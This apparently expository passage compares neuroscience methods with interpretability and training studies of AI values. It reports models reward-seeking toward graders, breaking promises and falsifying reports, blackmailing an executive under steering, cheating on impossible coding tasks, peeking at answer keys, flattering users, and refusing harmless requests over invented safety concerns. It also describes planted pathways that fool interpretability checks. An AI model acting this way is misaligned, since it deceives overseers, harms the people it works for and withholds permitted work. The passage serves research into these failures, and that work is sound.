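| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, in which models could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The last column alone would make the late checkpoint look more honest than the early one. The documents may have had side effects, because both sets made the early checkpoint break far fewer promises than before, possibly by drawing attention to honesty.

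All four checkpoints came from one training run, so the result is a single case history. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model with different training, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make a model follow its grader. Few outsiders can check the original finding directly, because leading developers rarely release intermediate checkpoints.

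### How a trait spreads during training

Højmark and colleagues suggest that working out what the grader will reward helps in almost any training task, whereas a narrower habit helps in only a few. *Physics of RL*, an essay, reaches a related hypothesis using a simplified mathematical model, in which more varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, formalizes such arguments in a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can test competing explanations. Van der Weij and colleagues argue that developers need to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common before they can design training changes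 that address the root cause.

A simpler equation shows how this kind of selection works. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adapted it from population genetics to predict how a model's behavior would change under GRPO. Let π be the share of the model's outputs that show some behavior, such as breaking a promise, and let L be the log-odds of that behavior, log(π/(1 − π)). Let g be the reward advantage of outputs with the behavior over outputs without it, in standard deviations. Then:

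dL/dt ≈ 2κηg × π(1 − π)

The left side is how fast the log-odds change, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. A behavior spreads if g is positive and declines if g is negative. The factor π(1 − π) appears because training compares a model's outputs with one another, and there is little to compare when nearly all or nearly none of them show the behavior.

With the same reward advantage, the log-odds therefore rise about 25 times faster when half the outputs show a behavior than when 1% do. Even if the rewards never changed, promise-breaking could stay rare for most of a run and then become common within a few checkpoints, with no sudden cause for a researcher to find at that point.

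The *Beam* report found that a model's behavior after supervised fine-tuning helped predict its behavior after reinforcement learning, although some behaviors became much more or less common. Adding the reward advantage improved the predictions. This limits how far the findings of Bhatia and colleagues extend. Supervised fine-tuning may settle a model's opinions if later training hardly rewards one opinion over another, but not if later training clearly favors one.

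The equation tracks behaviors, so it can't distinguish between values that lead to the same behavior. If a model that favors honesty and a model that favors pleasing the grader would give identical answers throughout training, both would earn the same rewards, so the rewards can't determine which value the model ends up with.

### What a change between checkpoints can mean

A test may not work on an early checkpoint. When Liu and colleagues gave their multiple-choice questions to the base models, each model picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, so the researchers did not count these answers as preferences. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to use the format, but it also exposed them to opinions, so there is no usable measurement from before that exposure. Psychologists have a similar problem with small children, who can't fill in the questionnaire they will answer at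 18.

Later checkpoints may also give different answers for reasons unrelated to values. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, a small exploratory project, Zhong (2026) let a model choose its own rewards during reinforcement learning and tested it every 50 steps. Before training, the model always denied having feelings or being conscious. Many later checkpoints claimed one or the other, but many of these also said "Yes" to almost any question, so Zhong had to filter them out before drawing conclusions about how the models described themselves.

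New abilities can have the same effect. An early checkpoint might keep its promise to the supervisor because it doesn't realize that the forbidden tool would finish the job. A later one that breaks the promise may be just as honest but better at spotting the opportunity. Researchers can check for this by asking each checkpoint what using the tool would do, and comparing only those that answer correctly.

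Even when the change is real, knowing when it happened is not enough to identify its cause. Between the early and late o3 checkpoints, the model practiced many kinds of task and became more capable, and any of this could have made it more sensitive to the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested one possible cause by comparing two open-weight models with versions that had received extra reinforcement learning in cheating on tests. On one question of coding style, the extra training increased the shift toward the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Training a model to cheat can therefore make it follow the grader more, by an amount that depends on the model. To find out whether rewarded cheating also caused the trend in o3, someone at OpenAI would have to repeat the later training from the early checkpoint, leaving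 out the tasks that rewarded cheating.

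## Brain lesions compared with removing parts of a model

Checkpoints can show when a behavior appeared during training, but not which parts of the finished model produce it. To find out, a researcher can remove a part and see whether the behavior disappears. Neurologists have reasoned this way about the brain since the nineteenth century, but they depend on damage from strokes, tumors and accidents, because nobody may damage a healthy person's brain to learn what it does. A researcher studying a model can choose which part to remove and restore it afterward.

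### A patient whose conduct changed

A lesion is an area of damaged tissue. If people with a lesion in one part of the brain lose an ability that others keep, that part was probably necessary for the ability. Brain scans of healthy people can't show this, because a region may be active during a task that doesn't depend on it.

The patient EVR was a successful 35-year-old accountant when his personality began to change. Doctors found a large tumor pressing on both frontal lobes. Removing it left him with damage to the lobes' undersides and lower inner surfaces. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) recounts that he then lost his savings in a business with a former coworker whom their employer had fired. Several employers dismissed EVR for lateness and disorganization, and two marriages ended.

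Yet his verbal IQ two years after surgery was 120, and his answers to a personality questionnaire were normal. One examiner asked him about a psychiatrist who refused to treat a patient after learning that the patient had been forced into cannibalism to survive. EVR replied that the psychiatrist's duty was to treat the patient, not to judge him. Someone who tested only EVR's opinions about right and wrong would have found no problem.

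EVR's personality changed before the operation, so surgery can't be the whole cause. The evidence about his earlier character comes from his career and family life, not test scores. People with healthy brains also make bad investments. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* reports similar changes after damage to other areas, including the temporal lobes.

The record for Phineas Gage, a more famous patient, is worse. For twenty years after an iron rod passed through his frontal lobes in 1848, doctors mostly cited him as evidence that such an injury could leave the mind intact. His doctor did not publish a detailed account of his changed character until 1868.

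### Why brain lesions mislead

Strokes follow blood vessels, so areas that share an artery tend to be damaged together. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how far this can mislead researchers. They took brain scans of 581 stroke patients, picked one tiny spot and pretended that damage there caused a deficit. They labeled every patient with damage at that spot as having the deficit, then ran the standard analysis to see where it would locate the cause.

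Across 90,469 spots in the brain, the average error was 15.7 mm, enough to place a function in the wrong lobe. The errors tended to follow the blood vessels, so a larger sample would only make researchers more confident in the wrong answer. Analyzing the whole pattern of damage at once worked better in two simulated cases, but this method may require hundreds or thousands of patients.

Damage can also disturb distant, intact regions because they lose input from the damaged area. *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* (Jia, Sheng and Naeije, 2025) pooled 66 studies of 3,021 patients and found this effect in 53% of patients. Many researchers try to account for it by mapping each lesion onto the network of regions normally connected to the damaged area. But *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (van den Heuvel, Libedinsky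 and colleagues, 2026) found that this method gave much the same network for addiction, migraine and schizophrenia, and even for lesions placed at random. The method repeatedly averages rows from one table of brain connections, so its results mostly reflect that table.

The effects of an injury also change with time, partly because the brain reorganizes. In *Late recovery from acquired sociopathy in a boy*, de Oliveira-Souza, Moll and colleagues describe a gentle adolescent who became severely antisocial after a frontal injury. Nine years later, his antisocial behavior was becoming sporadic and he was taking more care of his family. Researchers who first examined him at that point might have underestimated the injury's original effects.

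Finally, researchers rarely have measurements from before the injury. Loring and Meador describe a partial exception, a man called K.M. who damaged both frontal lobes at 16 and became violent and epileptic. When he was 27, a surgeon removed about a third of each lobe. His IQ score then rose from 83 to 94, perhaps because of practice and a different version of the test. He also became considerate and popular, apparently because the damaged tissue had been disrupting healthy regions, so a malfunctioning part can do more harm than a missing one.

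### Single and double dissociations

A single dissociation occurs when damage impairs one task but spares another. The patient EVR could say how people should behave but did not behave that way himself. His case is weak evidence that the two tasks depend on different parts of the brain, because managing a real life may be harder than answering questions about one, and any damage may impair the harder task first.

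A double dissociation adds a second patient with the opposite pattern, which can't be explained by one ability simply being harder than the other. For EVR, this would be someone who behaves well but can't say what good behavior is. Loring and Meador describe two people who had frontal injuries before the age of 16 months, but they did badly at both behaving well and saying what good behavior is, presumably because they had never learned the rules that EVR could still recite.

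Researchers often treat a double dissociation as proof of separate modules. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites one as evidence that the brain stores the sounds of words it hears separately from those of words it produces. But a double dissociation can also occur without separate modules. In an invented example, ten parts of a network all contribute to two tasks, refusing undeserved praise and admitting a mistake. Part 1 contributes 1 unit to refusing praise and 10 to admitting mistakes, part 2 contributes 2 and 9, and so on up to part 10, which contributes 10 and 1. Each task gets 55 units in total. Removing part 1 would mainly reduce the units for admitting mistakes, and removing part 10 would mainly reduce those for refusing praise, even though both tasks use all ten parts.

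Removing parts 8, 9 and 10 takes 27 units (49%) from the praise task and only 6 (11%) from the mistake task. Removing parts 1, 2 and 3 does the reverse. This is a double dissociation, even though every part serves both tasks and the parts aren't divided into modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same has happened in a real network. In 1993, Plaut and Shallice produced opposite deficits by damaging a small neural network that had no separate modules.

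### How ablation works

Researchers call the removal of part of a model ablation. A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Test the intact model.
2. Choose a component, such as a whole layer or one of the attention heads, which move information from one place in the context to another.
3. Replace the component's output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its output for a different input.
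4. Repeat the same tests with everything else unchanged.
5. Restore the component and check that the original results return.

Removing parts of a model avoids several problems with brain lesions. The researcher chooses where the damage goes, has a full set of measurements from before it, and doesn't have to account for gradual recovery, because the weights stay fixed.

The model can keep running because each layer adds its output to a running total that the next layer receives:

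New total = old total + layer's output

Ablation changes only the last term, but the choice of replacement affects the result. Suppose a component outputs 5 on most text and 7 when the context mentions that someone will check the work. Replacing the output with 0 removes the information about checking, but the later layers were trained on values near 5, so the model may break down for reasons unrelated to honesty. If one text in ten mentions a check, the average output is 5.2, and replacing the output with this average removes the information with less disruption. To test whether the information makes the model honest when someone will check, the researcher can replace the 7 with the 5 from a matching conversation that doesn't mention a check.

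An average can also be a value that a component never produces. If a component outputs 3 half the time and −3 the other half, its average is 0. Using the component's output from another input avoids this, but the result then depends on which input the researcher picks.

Later layers can also compensate for a removed component. Their weights don't change, but the running total they receive does, and they may respond differently as a result. Suppose two components can each lead the model to correct the manager who praises it for a teammate's work, and the later one adds nothing if the earlier one has already acted. If a researcher removes only the earlier one, the later one acts and the model stays honest. Removing only the later one changes nothing either. A researcher who tests them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters, so it helps to remove them together as well.

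Some components may be redundant. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) set randomly chosen weights to zero in three models that find objects in images. In one model, zeroing half the weights in one attention component lowered a score for locating objects by 39 percentage points. Similar damage to another component barely affected that score and slightly improved how well the model identified the objects. The researchers thought the running total already carried the information that the next component needed.

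### Comparing damaged models with stroke patients

Two studies from 2026 compared damaged language models with people who have aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Roll and colleagues used five models with about 1 billion weights each. They targeted seven sets of weights in each layer, four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part, which processes each position in the text separately. They set 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the chosen weights to zero. Another AI model then checked 112,426 outputs and 6,000 human texts, including 1,000 from people without aphasia, for symptoms of aphasia.

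Damage to either the feed-forward or the attention components produced at least one symptom in slightly more than half of the outputs. Feed-forward damage more often led to vague or formulaic text that drifted off topic, while attention damage more often led to false starts and errors resembling mispronunciations. Problems with grammar and meaning were most common after damage to early layers, and damage to the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect. Replacing weights with their average instead of zero gave similar results, so the choice of replacement does not always matter.

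The models' symptoms differed considerably from people's:

| Symptom | Human texts | Model texts |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Getting stuck in repetition | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Symptoms also clustered differently in people and models. In a smaller set of texts that human experts had labeled, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classic aphasia syndrome, compared with none of 255 model samples. Some of the models' repetition may come from the test settings, which made them always output the most probable next word. In a model with 7 billion weights, removing a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, so the researchers had to damage several layers at once to produce any. Results from small models may therefore overstate how much larger models depend on any single part.

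Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, found more similarity. They added random noise to the weights of single layers in a model with 13 billion weights, then gave it picture-naming and sentence-completion tests that stroke patients had taken. Using data from 214 patients for the first test and 184 for the second, they built a statistical tool that uses the kinds of errors a person makes to predict where their brain is damaged. They applied this tool to the model's errors and compared the predicted damage with the real damage in the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's.

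The prediction matched those five patients better than it matched randomly chosen ones in 67.1% of conditions for picture naming and 68.3% for sentence completion. The average improvement in correlation was small, at 0.013 for picture naming and 0.071 for sentence completion. The model made far fewer sound-based errors than patients, probably because it handles whole words and word fragments instead of individual sounds.

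This is weak evidence that the model is organized like a brain. The tool receives only the proportions of each kind of error, so any system with the same proportions would get the same score, whatever its internal structure. The very small p-values were also calculated by counting thousands of ways of damaging one model as independent cases. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that the link between types of error and brain pathways may come from the human data used to build the tool. Several of them have a financial interest in patents on the method.

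The two studies even had conflicting results for early layers, which mattered most in Roll's small models but were relatively robust in Fridriksson's larger one. The models differed in size, and one team removed weights while the other added noise. K.M.'s case suggests that those two kinds of damage can have different effects.

### When a removal makes a model dishonest

Neither study tested values. But suppose a researcher removes a component and the model, which used to correct the manager, now accepts the praise. The component may have supplied a motive to be honest. Its removal may instead have left the model unable to work out who did the analysis, or unable to write a reply that contradicts someone. Different tests can separate these possibilities:

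| Test after the removal | Lost motive | Lost ability to tell who did the work | Lost means of contradicting someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask who did the analysis | Right answer | Wrong answer | Right answer |
| Tell the model to correct any false credit | Corrects it | Fails | Fails |
| Let it assign the credit by picking a name from a list | Takes the credit | Picks at random | Names the teammate |

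The researcher should also remove other components of the same size. If the model becomes dishonest whichever one is removed, the dishonesty results from general damage. It also helps to check whether the model can still write fluently and solve ordinary problems.

Choices can also become noisier while the subject's preferences stay the same. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) reviewed studies of people with damage in roughly the area that EVR lost. Some chose less consistently between goods such as foods, but the effects were small, and in one study their preferences varied more while still forming a coherent ranking. If a model's rate of honest choices falls from 80% to 50%, it may be picking at random. Offering it a choice between $10 and $1 would help test this, because a model that has lost only its honesty should still take the $10.

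Removing a component can also release a behavior that it had been suppressing. Loring and Meador describe two patients with frontal tumors whose surroundings seemed to determine what they did. At a buffet, a man from a wealthy background helped himself to food, while a woman who had worked as a domestic servant began arranging glasses and offering to serve. Similarly, a model might accept the praise because it now agrees with whatever anyone says. To check, the researcher can have the manager say something false that doesn't benefit the model, such as the wrong date for a meeting. If the model agrees with that too, the removal has probably made it more compliant in general, and it may be as honest as before when nobody is pressing it to agree.

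Even a model that passes all these checks could resemble EVR, who gave good answers but acted badly. The tests therefore need to include tasks in which the model acts, such as filling in the form that decides who gets the raise. If removing a component makes the model less honest in those tasks and in unrelated settings but leaves its abilities intact, the component was probably necessary for something like a motive. The value may not be stored there, though, since the component may only pass on information from many others. If no single removal makes the model dishonest, it may still value honesty, because the tendency could depend on many parts that can compensate for each other's loss.

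## Optogenetics compared with activation patching

Removing part of a brain or a model can show that a behavior depends on that part, but not whether activity there is enough to produce the behavior. To test that, a researcher has to create the activity and see what the subject does. Neuroscientists do this in animals with optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off. Researchers who have a model's weights can overwrite its activations or add to them. Either method can change a subject's choices almost at once, but the cause the researcher introduces may not be the one that normally produces those choices.

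### How light controls neurons

Some algae make a protein called channelrhodopsin, which forms a channel in the cell's outer membrane and opens in blue light. Neuroscientists put the gene for this protein into a harmless virus, which they inject into one area of an animal's brain. The infected neurons then make the channel. When light arrives through an implanted optical fiber, the channels open, positively charged ions flow in, and the neurons fire within milliseconds. Other light-sensitive proteins silence neurons.

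Electrical stimulation, the older method, is less selective than optogenetics. *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* explains that a current activates nerve fibers passing through the site as well as the cells there. With optogenetics, researchers can restrict the gene that makes cells respond to light to one place or one type of cell.

In *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011) used this precision to target a region less than a millimeter long, deep in the brain, where electrical stimulation had failed to make mice attack. Male mice rarely attack females or castrated males. When the researchers turned on the light, 11 of 16 males attacked them within four to five seconds, and 9 of those 11 attacked again in a second session days later. Mice with few infected cells and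 mice injected with salt water did not respond.

Whether the light caused an attack depended on the situation. It had little visible effect when no other animal was in the cage. Two of eight mice attacked an inflated glove that lay still, and six attacked it when it moved. Before mating began, the light caused attacks on females in more than 80% of trials, but during mating the same light often did not. Light four times as strong then caused attacks in five of seven males.

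Lin and colleagues also tested whether natural aggression depends on these cells. They gave 33 mice a gene for a different channel, which silences neurons when a drug is present. After receiving the drug, the mice started fighting later and fought for less time, and a quarter of them did not attack at all. Their aggression returned within eight days.

The researchers took the attacks on the glove as evidence that the cells contribute to a motive to attack, beyond helping a mouse recognize a rival by smell. But the light may also have made any moving object seem like a rival. *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior* illustrates the same ambiguity with a hypothetical treatment that makes rodents press a lever less often for cocaine. The treatment may have reduced their motivation, but it may equally have changed their attention or the drug's effects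 on the body.

Researchers can hardly use optogenetics to study motives in people, because they would have to inject a virus into a healthy brain, permanently alter some of its cells and implant a fiber. *Optogenetics, Sex, and Violence in the Brain*, a review of research on aggression, notes that such genetic tools work best in mice. Early human trials have targeted cells in the eye, to restore some sight to blind patients. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brains of people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, but they choose the site to suit the treatment, and the current affects many types of cell.

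### When silencing one area disrupts another

Even in animals, the results can mislead. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats keep this skill after permanent damage to the motor cortex, an area that helps control movement. But they performed very badly when the researchers temporarily silenced a small part of that area with a drug, and stimulating the area with light also disrupted the skill.

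The researchers discovered the discrepancy by accident, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. An injection had damaged one rat's motor cortex, so they destroyed that part completely to compare the effects. Ten days later, the rat could still press the lever correctly without having practiced since.

The researchers found the explanation in zebra finches. Silencing an area called Nif made an adult bird's song resemble a young bird's babble, but birds whose Nif had been destroyed sang normally when they started again two days later. Nif sends signals to another area, HVC, which is essential for song. When the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain, HVC's activity dropped sharply, then recovered over the following hours. HVC could support normal song without Nif, but it needed time to adjust to the sudden loss of input.

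Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, told Scientific American that techniques such as optogenetics may show that a circuit can perform a function without showing that it normally does. The same doubt applies to the silencing experiment in mice, since the drug may have disrupted other areas involved in attack. The doubt is smaller there because the researchers had also found, by recording cells in the region, that 41% fired more when the mouse met another male.

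A language model with fixed weights never recovers in this way, so researchers lack the clue that exposed the problem in rats and birds. If removing one component deprives a later layer of the kind of input it received in training, the disruption lasts as long as the removal does. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving the later layer an input that the model has actually produced.

### How activation patching works

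Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to such methods for non-experts, illustrates it with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one activation from the first run into the second makes the model answer "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer.

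To test honesty, a researcher could use two versions of the conversation in which a manager praises the model for a teammate's work. In version A, the manager mentions that someone will check who did it. In version B, he makes a remark of the same length about the weather. The procedure is:

1. Run A and store its activations.
2. Run B and record how strongly the model favors the honest reply.
3. Run B again, but replace the activation at one site, such as one layer at one position in the text, with the stored activation from A.
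4. Measure how much of the gap between A and B the replacement closes.
5. Repeat for other sites and other pairs of conversations.

The usual measure is:

Normalized effect = (patched − B) / (A − B)

Suppose the researcher subtracts the model's score for the dishonest reply from its score for the honest one, and gets 3 in A, −1 in B and 2 in the patched run. The normalized effect is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so the patch closes three-quarters of the gap between B and A. An effect of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it closed the whole gap. Effects can fall outside this range, and they become unstable if the score differences in A and B are nearly equal.

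The number also depends on the scale. If these are the only two replies and the scores are log-odds, the probability of an honest reply is about 0.95 in A, 0.27 in B and 0.88 in the patched run. The same patch therefore closes about 90% of the gap in probability.

This experiment tests whether the activation from A is sufficient to make the model honest in B. It is sufficient only in combination with everything else in B, just as the light caused an attack only when the mouse had something to attack.

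To test necessity, the researcher reverses the patch and puts B's activation into A. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) uses this reasoning to identify the components a model needs to understand an idiom, counting a component as necessary if patching it makes the idiomatic reading less likely. In the honesty example, suppose the reverse patch lowers A's score only from 3 to 2.5, an eighth of the gap. Patching the site can then make the model honest in B, but the model's honesty in A barely depends on it, probably because other sites carry the same information.

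### Patching, ablation and steering

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a chosen direction to its activations. A direction is a list of numbers, one for each number in the activation. A common way to find one is to average the activations from text that shows a trait and subtract the average from text that doesn't. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) gives the formula for adding it:

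h′ = h + λv

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction and λ is the strength. A negative λ pushes the model the other way.

The three operations are easiest to compare on a single number. Suppose that part of an activation is 2 in conversation B and 4 in conversation A, and the researcher changes it in B:

| Operation | What happens to the 2 | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Becomes 0, or an average | Does the behavior need this part? |
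| Patching | Becomes 4, as in A | Does this part carry the difference between A and B? |
| Steering | Becomes 12, if the researcher adds 10 | Can more of this produce the behavior? |

Like activation patching, optogenetics lets a researcher change activity at one site, at a chosen moment, in an otherwise intact subject, and stop at will. But light usually makes many neurons fire together, perhaps in a pattern the brain never produces, which is closer to strong steering. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes stimulating neurons in natural patterns as an emerging challenge. A researcher working with a model can copy a pattern from another run.

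### Steering a model's preferences

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents how much the model favors a task. They repeatedly offered the open-weight model Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and asked it to complete one from each pair. They used its choices to calculate a score for each task, then found the direction that best predicted the scores.

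The researchers added this direction to the model's activations as it read one task and subtracted it as it read the other. The model chose the favored task from about 1% to about 99% of the time, depending on the strength and sign of the change. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between activations and choices, because they changed the activations directly.

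The same direction also affected behavior that had nothing to do with choosing between tasks. Applying it to the whole text raised the model's compliance with a set of harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Pushing the other way made the model refuse some harmless requests, citing invented safety problems. In another test, pushing the same way on one passage of a routine business document made the model raise nonexistent ethical concerns 49% of the time, compared with 2% when a different, neutral passage was steered. At twice the strength that had produced the 65% compliance, 97% of responses were incoherent.

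In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, a direction predicted the model's preferences even more accurately than the one in Gemma did, but steering along it had no comparable effect on choices. A direction can therefore predict a preference without giving researchers a way to control it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's different architecture may explain the difference.

The direction appears to represent whatever the current character favors, rather than one fixed set of values. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, harmful responses scored higher along the direction than harmless ones, and steering along it in open-ended conversation made the character more evil.

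### Steering with emotion concepts

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did similar experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then used its activations on the stories to find a direction for each emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

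First, they asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the type of rating used in chess. Adding the direction for "blissful" as the model read an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model would otherwise choose half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile".

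They then used a version of the blackmail scenario that Macar and colleagues had studied. The unsteered model blackmailed the executive over his affair in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" direction, at about a twentieth of the typical size of the activations, raised this to 72%. Subtracting the same amount, or adding the "calm" direction, lowered it to zero.

Steering the model more strongly toward an emotion did not always increase blackmail. With the "angry" direction, blackmail peaked at a low strength and then declined. At high strength, the model sometimes told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat. Optogenetic stimulation can also produce different behaviors at different strengths. *Female mouse tears contain an anti-aggression pheromone* describes a later experiment on one type of cell in the region that Lin and colleagues studied.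 Weak stimulation made males mount other mice, stronger stimulation produced both mounting and attacks, and the strongest produced only attacks.

The emotion directions also affected how often the model cheated on impossible programming tasks. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" direction and about 70% when they added it. Both rates come from steered runs. In one transcript, the model cheated though its reasoning showed no sign of desperation, so a researcher who only read the text would have missed the cause.

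Steering that improved one behavior could make another worse. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and subtracting them made it harsher. When a user claimed that his paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed. The model encouraged the belief when "loving" was added. When "calm" was subtracted, it swore at him and told him to see a psychiatrist immediately.

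### How both methods can find the wrong cause

Patching is less artificial than strong steering, but it can still create an unnatural state. The inserted activation is normal in conversation A and the activations around it are normal in conversation B, but the model may never produce the two together. The mismatch may be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so the patch gives the expected answer for the wrong reason.

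Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested for this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. They then intervened more than 1.4 million times and checked which results disappeared when they switched the pathways off. One of their methods searches automatically for a direction that changes an answer, for instance from "he" to "she". When they ran that search on models with easily detected pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on pronouns relied mainly on the planted pathways.

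Discarding patches that look unusual is a natural precaution, but Liu and Chen found that measures of distance from normal activity were unreliable. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' outputs, uses this kind of measure to flag inserted activations far from the site's normal range. In Liu and Chen's tests, patches that worked through a planted pathway looked more normal than the others by some distance measures. Keeping later neurons within their usual ranges and checking whether the answer persisted worked better, though this often failed when the planted pathway combined only ordinary levels of activity in an unusual way.

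Experiments with planted pathways show what can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one grammar test where researchers barred the search from using the main direction. Automatic searches therefore need more checking than simple patches, because they will use any route that produces the desired answer.

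Side effects on other functions are easier to trace in a model than in a brain. Watkins de Jong (2023) notes that researchers who use optogenetics often record no neurons at all, or only those near the light, although distant ones can respond too. A researcher with the model's weights can record every later activation and rerun as many unrelated tests as they like. The researchers found the changes in Gemma's refusals and ethical warnings because they tested for them.

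Backup pathways, which language models can also have, cause a different mistake. Electrically stimulating either of two areas of the primate brain triggers rapid eye movements. Yet permanently destroying one of them causes only a temporary problem, according to *Methods matter*, because the other can compensate. Stimulation alone would make each area look like the cause, even though destroying one at a time would make neither look necessary.

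Finally, steering along a direction may produce a behavior that normally has another cause. Gilg and colleagues found several unrelated directions that tracked Gemma's preferences, and they do not claim that theirs is the only one. A model steered toward "desperate" may blackmail someone for a different reason than a model that does so without steering, just as alcohol and anger can each start a fight.

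### What steering shows about a model left alone

If steering makes a model lie, the model is capable of lying and an internal change is enough to cause it. This doesn't show that the model had a hidden wish to deceive, just as using light to make male mice attack gloves didn't show that they had always wanted to. Similarly, a developer who steers a model into perfect honesty learns how to make it honest but still doesn't know whether it was honest before.

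Researchers need evidence from unsteered runs to connect a steered behavior with a model's ordinary values. The direction should be active before the model makes the choice, and lowering it to its level in a neutral conversation should make the behavior less common. The blackmail experiment comes close to the second test, since subtracting the "desperate" direction reduced blackmail from 22% to zero. But subtracting a fixed amount can also push a model into an unnatural state of the opposite kind, so patching in the level from a neutral conversation would be a better test.

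Natural causes may also be too weak to have the same effect. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of states in models that resemble distress or well-being, and found that states produced by ordinary conversation were weaker than steered ones. In one of the studies, steering along a "pain" direction raised the rate of harmful choices from 0–4% to 25–75%. Some conversations activated that direction without steering, but the model then never chose the harmful option.

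Other behavior appears without steering. When Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected Gemma's answers, the model expressed more frustration and broke more rules. The rate at which it looked at an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. These results, which the researchers call preliminary, are better evidence about ordinary use than a steering experiment is, because a real user could reject a model's answers too.

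Jhaveri and colleagues argue that such states can make a model behave badly even if its goals are acceptable. In their view, steering toward desperation increased blackmail without changing the model's goals or its understanding of the situation. Nobody has shown that the goals stayed the same, and the steering may have made survival matter more to the character the model was playing. If Jhaveri and colleagues are right, the rate of blackmail is a poor measure of the model's values, because it can more than triple while those values stay fixed.

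Steering may be more useful for measuring how firmly a model holds a tendency. Male mice needed stronger light to attack during mating, presumably because the light had to overcome a competing drive. A researcher could likewise measure how strongly they must steer a model toward dishonesty before it lies half the time, instead of how large a reward they must offer, and compare the results across settings. The comparison works only within one model and one steering direction, because the same strength can have very different effects in other models or directions.

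## Harmful and deceptive experiments that ethics rules forbid on people

Researchers can usually steer a model toward pain or desperation without asking an ethics committee, but no committee would let a psychologist do anything similar to a person. Committees would also refuse to let a psychologist deprive a child of part of a normal upbringing, train someone to harm others, or convince a participant that a deadly emergency is real. AI researchers now do versions of all three, and the results are directly relevant to studying values, because a value is easiest to see when acting on it requires a sacrifice. But some AI experiments have affected uninvolved people, and philosophers disagree about whether other experiments could harm the models themselves.

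### What the rules allow

In 1947, after convicting Nazi doctors of deadly experiments on prisoners, American judges in Nuremberg set out ten conditions for research on people, now called the Nuremberg Code. Participants must consent voluntarily and be free to stop. Researchers may not run an experiment they expect to kill or disable someone, except perhaps when the doctors running it are also subjects.

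The Code had little effect on American research at first. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama. It misled them about their illness and left them untreated, even after penicillin became the standard cure. The scandal led Congress to create a commission, whose Belmont Report (1979) set out three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits, and justice forbids them to shift the risks onto the poor or powerless.

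US federal agencies turned these principles into regulations known as the Common Rule, which covers research that they conduct or fund. Apart from some low-risk studies, an institutional review board must approve the research in advance. The board can waive informed consent, or let researchers leave something out of it, but only if:

- the study poses no more than minimal risk, roughly that of daily life or a routine examination
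- the researchers could not practicably do it otherwise
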